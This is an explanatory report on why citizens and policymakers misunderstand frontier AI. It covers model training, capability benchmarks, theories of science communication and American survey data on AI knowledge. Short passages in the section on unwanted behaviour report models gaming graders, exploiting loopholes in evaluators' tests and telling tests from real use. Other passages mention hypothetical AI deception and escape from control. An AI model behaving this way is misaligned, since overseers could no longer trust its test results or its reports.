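# Why Public Understanding of Frontier AI Lags: Communication Between Technical Experts, Policymakers and Citizens

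## What there is to understand about frontier AI, and what counts as lagging

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A spam filter or a chess program does one job, whereas a general-purpose system can summarise a contract, write computer code and suggest a recipe. A handful of companies build the leading systems. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2, three versions of Gemini 4, and GPT-6.2 Astra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life.

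Most citizens neither build nor study frontier AI systems, and nor do most of the lawmakers who may have to regulate them. People often complain that public understanding lags, meaning that voters and politicians picture a technology older, simpler or more closely supervised than the one that exists. Whether this complaint is fair depends a good deal on what voters and politicians are asked about.

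### Making a language model, and getting an answer out of it

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to produce text. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote, a language model has no such instructions for grammar, chemistry or manners. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of weights.

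Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the true next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats with the next stretch of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this goes on for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns regularities such as what a noun is without anyone specifying them, because encoding them in the weights lowers the penalty.

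At this stage the model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Further training with feedback changes that. People rate sample answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the sort of answer they prefer more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can check the result, so the reward can depend on whether the answer is right.

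A riddle that Bengio and colleagues reprint shows what happens when somebody then uses the model. The prompt asks what is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. One model wrongly answered that it was a sugar cube and defended the answer line by line. To produce a reply, the model computes probabilities for the first word, the software picks a word and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. Once the reply reads "The answer is a", the rest depends heavily on the next word. If that word is "sugar", then "cube" is nearly certain, and everything after it continues a text in which the answer is a sugar cube. That is why the model went on to explain that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The model does not have to check its answer against a store of facts at any point in this process.

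A newer "reasoning" model, given the same riddle, first wrote a long intermediate text, which developers call a chain of thought. It tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean as the better fit, especially with the "morning light" in the first line. The model still worked one word at a time, but its final answer came after this comparison, which took more computing.

Companies also build other software around the model. When a chatbot searches the web, this software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model continues. In an AI agent, the model's output includes commands, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries them out and returns the results to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. So "it only predicts the next word" correctly describes the model but is a poor guide to what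 the whole system can do.

### Why developers cannot look up what a model has learned

A developer can print out every weight in a model and learn little about how it works. What the network has learned about coffee, for example, is spread across many weights, each of which also affects outputs about other things. An algorithm set those weights without recording what each one does. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of activity inside a network correspond to which concepts, and they have had some success with parts of models. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless describe the inner workings as "poorly understood". Reading a model's chain of thought does not solve the problem, because it is also output and need not match the computation that led to the answer.

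This is also why models can develop unwanted behaviour that nobody programmed. Feedback strengthens whatever scores well, and the score only approximates what the developers want. If raters cannot check a claim and tend to prefer a confident reply, the model will learn to sound confident even where confidence is misplaced. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often find loopholes in evaluators' tests, and more often distinguish a test from real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest model was very good at producing what an automated grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had meant. This is one commentator's impression, but it describes the mechanism well.

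Gebru and Bender (2026) object to this account in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that poor security was behind the AI hacking incidents of that summer, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. Both accounts can be true. Nobody wrote the behaviour into the model, but a company still chose the training, the safeguards and the release date.

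### How quickly an explanation goes out of date

People test what a model can do by setting it tasks, because they cannot determine its abilities by inspecting it. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. This does not mean that the agent can do half of anyone's job, and as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, the tasks come only from programming and AI research.

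METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best models then had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that takes its numbers from The Information, gives the new horizon as about a working week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At the earlier rate, the horizon would grow a little over threefold in a year, and at the newer rate it would grow about tenfold.

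OpenAI's figures for its own research staff support the same conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

How far any of this carries over to ordinary work is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about real tasks inside the two companies to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark, at the same 80% success rate, were 33 times the OpenAI figure. METR itself found that models were weak at some tasks that a program can't mark. When it asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests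 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How long a task agents can handle in ordinary work is therefore very uncertain, but it is much less uncertain that the length is increasing, since even the OpenAI series that Naam prefers goes up over the year.

Knowledge of what AI can do goes out of date quickly, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to explain it. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed carrying out multi-day projects independently among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Nine months later, METR was reporting success on software tasks of about a week. Benchmark tasks differ from office projects, so the February statement may still be largely true. But an official who had memorized it would by then have needed to add a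 qualification, and would have had no particular reason to know one was needed.

### Four things a person may or may not understand

People are often right about one aspect of frontier AI and wrong about another, so it helps to separate a system's mechanism (how it is made and produces its output), its present capabilities, its likely future capabilities, and who decides about it.

A person can understand how a model works and still misjudge what it can do. A programmer might explain next-word prediction correctly but wrongly infer from it that a model cannot solve a hard mathematics problem it has never met. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. The reverse is probably more common. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day may know exactly which letters it drafts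 well and when it invents a reference, but believe that it copies its answers from a database.

Even specialists who know what current AI can do may misjudge how fast it will improve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes doing so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she knew that the best model on METR's chart could do five-hour software tasks about half the time. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40. By early March a new model was estimated at around 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours), and she called her forecasts much too conservative.

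Understanding frontier AI includes knowing that the companies mostly decide which models to release and who can use them. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than its sister model, mainly to organisations that pass its own checks. A person who has never opened a chatbot may understand the companies' role better than someone who follows every release but supposes that a public authority must approve a frontier model before it goes on sale.

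Worry is a separate matter again. A well-informed person can be calm or alarmed, and so can an ill-informed one.

### Experts, policymakers and citizens

This report compares three groups. Technical experts build frontier AI or study it for a living. Policymakers are the elected representatives, officials and staff who write or apply the rules. Citizens are everyone else, including many people who use AI every day.

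The word "expert" covers people who see different evidence and have different things at stake. Company staff know the unreleased models, but they also work for firms that gain when the public is impressed. OpenAI presented the launch of GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era", and its president called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most of what a skilled human can. Academics are freer to be unimpressed but often have access only to the public models. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, alongside findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.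 Policy researchers, at institutes such as RAND, ask what governments should do under this uncertainty. One of them, Rachel Steratore, says now is the time to prepare for AI that helps to build its own successor, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

A survey's "expert view" depends on whom the organisers invited. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, is a forecasting survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

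### What a fair test needs

Measuring whether public understanding lags requires a fixed point of comparison, such as a question with a known answer. One example is whether a chatbot looks up its replies in a database of ready-made answers. Disagreeing with the average expert about whether AI is dangerous does not show that a citizen lags, because that question has no known answer. Questions about AI's capabilities and the law also need a date, because the answers can change. Someone who used the February list of things AI cannot do to grade answers in November could mark correct ones wrong.

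The other kind is a forecast that can be checked later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The longest at the time the survey opened was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR posted 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question had a set measure, a deadline and a body that publishes the result, so anyone will be able to see how far off the experts and everyone else were.

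The same survey asked whether and when, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put the date at 2050. The experts' own opinion will settle this question, and that may take decades. If citizens expect a later date, the difference between the two forecasts is an expectation gap, and nobody can yet say which group is behind.

Some questions about frontier AI have answers that outsiders cannot get. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic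 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. A senator therefore cannot tell how strong the evidence for the doubling is, however carefully she reads the published report.

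## Theories of why public understanding falls behind

When a company removes evidence from a report, as Anthropic did with METR's, outside experts cannot see that evidence either. Secrecy therefore explains little of the gap in knowledge between those experts and ordinary citizens. Most of what outside experts know about frontier AI is public, and anyone with an internet connection can read how developers train a language model. Researchers have tried for decades to explain why so few people acquire this kind of knowledge. They mostly had other sciences in mind, so applying their theories to AI takes some care.

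### The deficit model

The oldest theory is that people distrust or misjudge a technology because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will fix this. Its critics call it the deficit model. They often have in mind *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 Royal Society report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group argued that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry, and that an uninformed public was easily misled about diet and medicine. It also thought that people judged risks badly. Some seemed to want risk-free nuclear power stations, which the group blamed in good part on a mistaken belief that science can deliver absolute safety. People also did not know how risks compare. The group noted that of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking.

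Bodmer's group was more cautious than the label suggests. It expected wider understanding to lead to better-informed decisions, but not to agreement about the best answer. It also admitted that hardly anyone had measured what the public understood. Nearly all the evidence it received came from people who worked in or around science, and they all agreed that the public understood too little. Gregory describes a later survey that gave firmer numbers. Over a third of people believed that the Sun circles the Earth, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things.

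Ignorance of that sort is real, but the deficit model also assumes that knowledge changes attitudes. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this link using the raw data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included a factual quiz, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions about attitudes to science or to a particular technology. The researchers estimated how strongly quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, gender and education, then pooled the 499 estimates.

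The pooled figure was 0.08, which means that a person who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz was, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. This is a small difference. Suppose two people are alike except that one scores higher than 16% of the population on the quiz and the other higher than 84%. If the first person's attitude is average, we would expect the second to be more favourable than about 56% of the population.

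The link is weak but probably not due to chance. When Allum and colleagues added 200 hypothetical results of zero correlation to their data, the overall correlation fell only to 0.05. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

The link between knowledge and attitudes also depends on the subject. General scientific knowledge predicted attitudes to science in general somewhat better (0.14), but it did not predict attitudes to genetically modified food at all, and for environmental science the relationship was slightly negative. When the quiz covered biology and genetics instead, there was a small link with attitudes to modified food (about 0.07, summing the coefficients in the researchers' model). Studies of whether understanding AI changes people's minds should therefore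 test knowledge of AI rather than of science in general.

None of this shows that knowledge causes the attitude, and Allum and colleagues do not claim that it does. People who already like science may read more about it. Some earlier studies they review point to a different effect of knowledge. One found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were often strongly for or against it, which suggests that knowledge can strengthen opinions without making them more favorable. Sturgis and Allum concluded in an earlier analysis that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in a more complicated way than the deficit model describes.

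The deficit model traditionally predicts that people who learn more about a technology will view it more favourably. For AI, it predicts that they will move towards the experts' views, but the experts disagree. Some AI specialists think that the public is too frightened and hope that explanation will calm it, while others think that it is too calm and hope that explanation will worry it. Both groups assume that the public lacks knowledge, but they can't both be right about whether the facts will make people more or less worried.

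### Sheep farmers and the case for dialogue

The deficit model assumes that the experts have the facts right. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case where they did not. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the area, saying the ban would last about three weeks. When the three weeks ended, it extended the ban indefinitely.

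The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept ingesting it. Some farmers took the advice to hold on to their lambs until the levels fell, and lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

Farmers also knew things that the scientists needed but did not ask about. In one experiment, researchers spread a mineral on the ground to see if it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep onto the test plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence. The researchers went ahead anyway, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

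Many of the farmers in Wynne's study suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next to the affected hills. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium identified the source, since it was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in material from Sellafield. When the interviewers asked farmers why they did not believe this, many began talking about a fire at the site in 1957 and the secrecy that followed. The interviewers took a while to realise that this was the answer. The farmers were judging a claim about isotopes by how the same institutions had treated them thirty years before. They were not entirely wrong, as officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl.

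According to Wynne, people who seem not to understand an expert have often decided not to trust the institution behind the expert. This means people will trust an AI company's assurance about as much as its earlier assurances turned out to deserve, however clearly the new one is worded. It also means that companies lose trust when they claim more certainty than they have. "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" said a farmers' union representative.

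It is less clear how far the case applies to AI. Hill farmers had expert knowledge of sheep, while most citizens have no comparable knowledge of neural networks. Still, a translator or a nurse will know better than an AI developer what her own job involves. Distrust is also an unreliable guide to the truth. Some farmers accused the scientists of having known all along, while others accused them of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Wynne points out that these accusations contradict each other. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether the episode needed to be read as farmers and scientists defending their social identities. The farmers may just have noticed that the advice they received was bad.

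British policy nonetheless moved toward Wynne's view. In 2000 a House of Lords committee identified a "crisis of trust" in science and called for "a new mood for dialogue", according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*. The committee wanted openness and dialogue to become part of how scientific decisions were made, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003). Times Higher Education's leading article *Fill the knowledge gap and rebuild trust in science* (2000) announced a new model in which scientists had as much to learn as to communicate. When the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's themes in 2026, it found that public engagement had become much more two-way, but that many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant. This is not too surprising, because dialogue may repair trust and still leave people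 unable to explain how a chatbot produces an answer.

### Rational ignorance

Learning takes time that a citizen may reasonably decide to spend on other things. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A voter gains from studying an issue only if her vote changes the outcome, so her expected gain is the chance that her vote is decisive multiplied by what she has at stake. If that gain is worth less to her than the time and effort of learning, she is better off remaining ignorant.

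Suppose that an election will settle how the government regulates AI, that the better policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, and that her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 10 million. Her expected gain from reading about AI before she votes is $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. If she values an evening of reading at $50, it costs her 50,000 times her expected gain. Even this overstates her gain, because it assumes that she would otherwise have voted for the wrong policy and that one evening of reading is enough for her to choose the better one.

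The calculation changes if she also cares about other people. In a country of 300 million, each with the same $10,000 at stake, the better policy is worth $3 trillion in all. A one-in-10-million chance of securing it is worth $300,000, far more than her evening. Most people value a stranger's dollar less than their own. If she values it at a thousandth as much, the figure drops to $300, which is still more than her evening is worth. But if the reading also improves her chance of picking the right policy by only one percentage point, the figure drops to $3, and the reading is no longer worthwhile. So whether ignorance is rational depends on how much voters care about others and how much they learn from an evening's reading.

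The theory predicts that people will know the facts about AI that benefit them personally. An accountant has good reason to learn which errors a chatbot makes with tax rules, but almost no reason to learn who decides whether a company may release a new model. The theory also predicts that lawmakers will know considerably more than voters, because a single vote in a legislature is much more likely to be decisive. If they don't, the reason may be that learning takes time and effort, and legislators have hundreds of other subjects to keep up with.

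However, people learn many things that bring them no practical benefit. Football supporters know the league table by heart even though they cannot affect it, and curiosity may lead people to learn about AI in the same way. A second difficulty is that Downs's theory explains why people lack knowledge but not why they hold false beliefs. According to the theory, someone who has not bothered to find out how a chatbot works should answer "don't know" rather than say confidently that it copies its replies from a database.

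### The knowledge gap

In 1970 the communication researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed what became known as the knowledge-gap hypothesis. They argued that when the mass media spread information about a subject, people with more education and higher incomes learn it faster, so the gap between them and everyone else tends to grow. Educated people read more easily, already have some background knowledge that helps them understand the news, and have friends who talk about it.

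A knowledge gap between two groups can widen even when both learn more. If graduates score 40% on an AI quiz and other people score 20%, and a year of heavy news coverage raises those scores to 60% and 30%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

With most subjects, the gap should eventually close, because the graduates run out of things to learn and the others catch up. Frontier AI may be an exception because it keeps changing. By the time most people have heard that chatbots invent references, the well informed may be reading about agents that work for days on their own. Under the hypothesis, the gap would then never close, even though public knowledge increases every year.

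The knowledge gap between people with more and less schooling depends heavily on how closely an issue affects their lives. In later work, Tichenor and his colleagues found that gaps could narrow when an issue caused conflict in a community, since everyone had a reason to follow it and neighbours talked about it. If AI starts to take people's jobs, or if a town is fighting over a data centre, people with little schooling may learn about it quickly. Chatbots could narrow the gap, because they will explain AI in plain words to anyone who asks, but they could also widen it if mostly educated people think to ask.

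### The curse of knowledge

Explanations can also fail because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in 1989. In a well-known demonstration by the psychologist Elizabeth Newton, people tapped the rhythm of a familiar tune on a table and guessed how likely a listener was to recognise it. Their guesses were far too high because they heard the melody in their heads, while the listener heard only knocking.

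An AI researcher might tell a committee that somebody has stolen a model's weights. She sees this as an obvious emergency, since whoever has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. A committee member who doesn't know that the weights are the model may think somebody has stolen some laboratory equipment, and he might not ask because he can't tell that he has missed the important part.

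The scientists who told Bodmer's group that the public knew too little could still have overestimated what their own audiences knew. A researcher may believe that people in general know little about her field and still fail to notice that a particular word has confused them. For AI, the theory therefore predicts confusion at specific points, above all where specialists use ordinary words such as "model", "training" or "agent" in a special sense.

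The curse of knowledge is also fairly easy to overcome. A writer who tests a draft on five people outside the field will soon find the unclear sentences, and journalists and teachers do this for a living. The theory may explain why a given briefing failed, but it can't by itself explain why ignorance persists when good explanations are free. It also doesn't help a listener who understands two experts but finds that they disagree.

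### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He considers five sources of evidence. We can test how useful they are for AI with a hypothetical case in which two computer scientists testify before a parliamentary committee. One warns that AI systems could escape human control within ten years, and the other thinks this far-fetched.

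The members can begin with the arguments. Many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. One example is the claim that training is likely to produce a system that deceives its testers. But the members can still watch how each expert handles objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first has greater expertise. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which a good debater can have without knowing more. In debates about AI, an expert who works for a company may also be unable to reveal her best evidence.

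Counting the experts on each side seems an obvious next step. Goldman shows with a short calculation why this can mislead. Say that the first expert would give her warning with a probability of 80% if the danger were real and 40% if it were not. Her warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so a member who started at even odds should move to two to one, or 67%. For a second expert who agrees with her, what matters is

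*P*(second agrees with first, if the danger is real) ÷ *P*(second agrees with first, if it is not).

If the second expert is equally reliable and reached his view independently, the ratio is again 80 ÷ 40, and the odds double to four to one, or 80%. If he repeats the first expert's view nine times out of ten, whatever the truth, the ratio is 90 ÷ 90 and the odds stay at two to one. By the same reasoning, a hundred such followers add nothing. An open letter on AI risk with 500 signatures may therefore be much weaker evidence than 500 independent opinions if the signatories trained together and read the same few papers, and the same applies to 500 sceptics. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

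Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners believe. Credentials work best where a field has settled what counts as competence. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build and test models. It is much weaker evidence that she can judge how institutions, companies and armies will behave once the models are more capable, and the dispute about AI risk depends partly on such judgments.

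Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research which found that 38% of the work funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the work funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a motive to distort the truth, the novice should prefer the other. In the AI dispute, both usually have such a motive. A company scientist holds shares, a safety researcher's grants depend on people taking the danger seriously, and a prominent sceptic has a reputation to protect. Goldman also worries about bias across a whole field, because the novice then finds the same bias in everyone she consults.

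Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can work out now whether it will happen, but on the day everyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it does. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must know something, even if the novice cannot tell how.

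Judging forecasters by their track records works well for short-term forecasts about AI. Anyone can compare the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's predictions for METR's benchmark with the results METR later published, and Cotra checked her own forecasts this way. The claim before our committee is much harder to check. The members have to vote on a bill now, but they won't learn who was right about the next ten years until those years are over. No one could ever build a track record by correctly forecasting human extinction. And someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than others at predicting whether people will lose control of AI systems.

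Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". I expect a gloomier one for AI risk. The best of the five tests gives a result too late, and using the others well takes some of the knowledge that a novice lacks, such as which researchers are really independent of one another. I therefore expect many attentive citizens to either suspend judgment or choose their expert on other grounds.

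### Cultural cognition

One of those other grounds is whether an expert sounds like someone on one's own side. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, uses the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to fit their beliefs about facts to their group's position. Like Downs, he starts from how little effect one person has. What one person believes about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how she gets on with her friends, congregation or colleagues, so it is sensible for her to believe what they believe.

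Kahan and his colleagues found that disagreement about climate change between Americans with opposing cultural outlooks was greatest among those who scored best on scientific literacy and numeracy. If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, these people should have disagreed least. Kahan's explanation is that able people are better at finding reasons for what their group already thinks.

If AI becomes a party issue, with one party for strict regulation and the other against it, the theory predicts that the gap between their supporters will be largest among well-informed voters. Support for regulation might differ by five points between the parties among people who do badly on an AI quiz, and by 30 points among those who do well. Each side would also have its own view of who counts as an expert, and better explanations could widen the split. While the parties have no clear positions,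 none of this should happen, and knowledge should affect everyone's views in much the same way.

The same pattern could arise without anyone protecting their standing in a group. If supporters of one party mostly hear from company founders and supporters of the other mostly hear from the industry's critics, those who follow the news closely will disagree most, even if they all weigh what they hear honestly. Surveys can't easily separate these two explanations, but experiments that give both sides the same message from the same source have a better chance.

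### What would count against each theory

Several of these theories can be true together, though each also rules out some possibilities. For example, the same busy voter may skip the subject, distrust the companies and follow her party.

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deficit model | People who learn more about AI move no closer to the views of experts, even where the experts agree with each other |
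| Wynne's account of trust | People believe a company's assurances about AI just as readily after its earlier ones have proved false |
| Rational ignorance | Lawmakers whose votes could decide AI policy know no more about it than voters with the same education |
| Knowledge gap | Heavy news coverage of AI narrows the gap between graduates and others while both still have plenty to learn |
| Curse of knowledge | AI experts correctly predict which parts of their explanations outsiders will misunderstand |
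| Novice's problem with disagreeing experts | People without technical training regularly side with the AI expert who later proves right |
| Cultural cognition | The parties take opposite sides on AI, and their best-informed supporters are closer together than their least-informed ones |

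## Surveys of what citizens know, expect and fear

Testing most of these theories requires survey data on what people know about AI, what they expect it to do and how much it worries them. American pollsters have collected plenty since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they have asked about worry much more often than about knowledge.

### What people think happens when they ask a chatbot a question

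The most detailed quiz on mechanism knowledge, or how AI works, was run in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. They surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. Mishra (2026) used their published data in *How do people think AI works?* to work out how people had answered each question.

Given four options, 86% of people knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, and only a few thought that it mainly plays video games, controls robots or manages spreadsheets. People did much worse when asked what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question.

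| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned (the correct answer) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Regular users of AI did no better. Of them, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database.

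With four options, some people will guess correctly. Suppose a share *k* of adults know the answer and everyone else guesses at random. The share of correct answers is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to 0.28 gives *k* = 0.04, so only about 4% of Americans would know how a chatbot produces an answer. Given the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points, the true figure under this assumption could be anything from zero to about 8%.

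But people did not spread their guesses evenly. If 96% of them had, about 24% would have chosen each wrong answer, whereas 45% chose the database and 6% chose the human writer. Many people shared the same misconception. If almost everyone who didn't know the answer had that misconception, few people guessed correctly by luck, and the share who know the answer could be close to 28%. The quiz therefore leaves the number who understand the mechanism very uncertain, but it is better evidence that one particular mistake is common.

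It is less clear how firmly people hold this mistaken view. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Downs's theory suggests that many would have chosen that option. Someone who had never thought about the matter may have chosen the database because it sounded most sensible.

People have some reason to think of a chatbot as a database. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that searching for information was the most common use of chatbots. About 42% of all adults used chatbots this way, and 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. People who type a question into the box they have always used for searches will naturally suppose that the answer is produced in much the same way as search results.

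A respondent who says that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is sometimes partly right, and the quiz's answer key is too simple to reflect this. When a chatbot searches the web, most of the facts in its reply may come from a page its software has just found, so "looking up" describes the process better than "guessing" does. The database answer is still wrong, because the model writes the reply itself and can misreport the page. But a respondent who had watched a chatbot list its sources might well choose that answer as the closest to what she had seen. The quiz could have avoided the problem by asking about a chatbot without web access.

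Other questions had similar weaknesses. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, 33% said that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is wrong about pre-training but partly true of later training, when people rate sample answers. Asked what "hallucination" means, 51% correctly said that the AI makes things up, while 21% said that it creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. This question is partly a vocabulary test, since a lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case knows that chatbots make things up even if she has never met the word. People who don't use AI did slightly better on it than people who do (52% against 49%).

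Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much, but other polls suggest that many of them don't. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same share as in April 2025. Assuming the people in the two surveys are comparable, more than half of the believers (24 of the 45 percentage points) don't expect the answers to be reliable, even if everyone who trusts AI this much also believes in the database. They may think that the database is full of mistakes. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

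### Scores on other quizzes

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a newer quiz by Rutgers University researchers, who asked 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, and people who used AI every day scored 49%. Yet 82% of the daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be so, but comparing users and non-users at one time can't show it, because people who are confident with technology may start using AI sooner.

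A score of 48% is slightly below the 50% that a person would average by tossing a coin for each statement. The team's earlier quiz, from late 2024, shows why such scores are hard to interpret. It had eight statements, three true and five false, and people could also answer "not sure". Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that 23% got at least five right, which the researchers called high knowledge. Someone who marked every statement "inaccurate" without reading it would also have got five right, and someone who tossed a coin would have got at least five right about 36% of the time. The average was 3.3 out of eight, according to Search Engine Journal, probably because many people answered "not sure" instead of guessing and got no credit for it.

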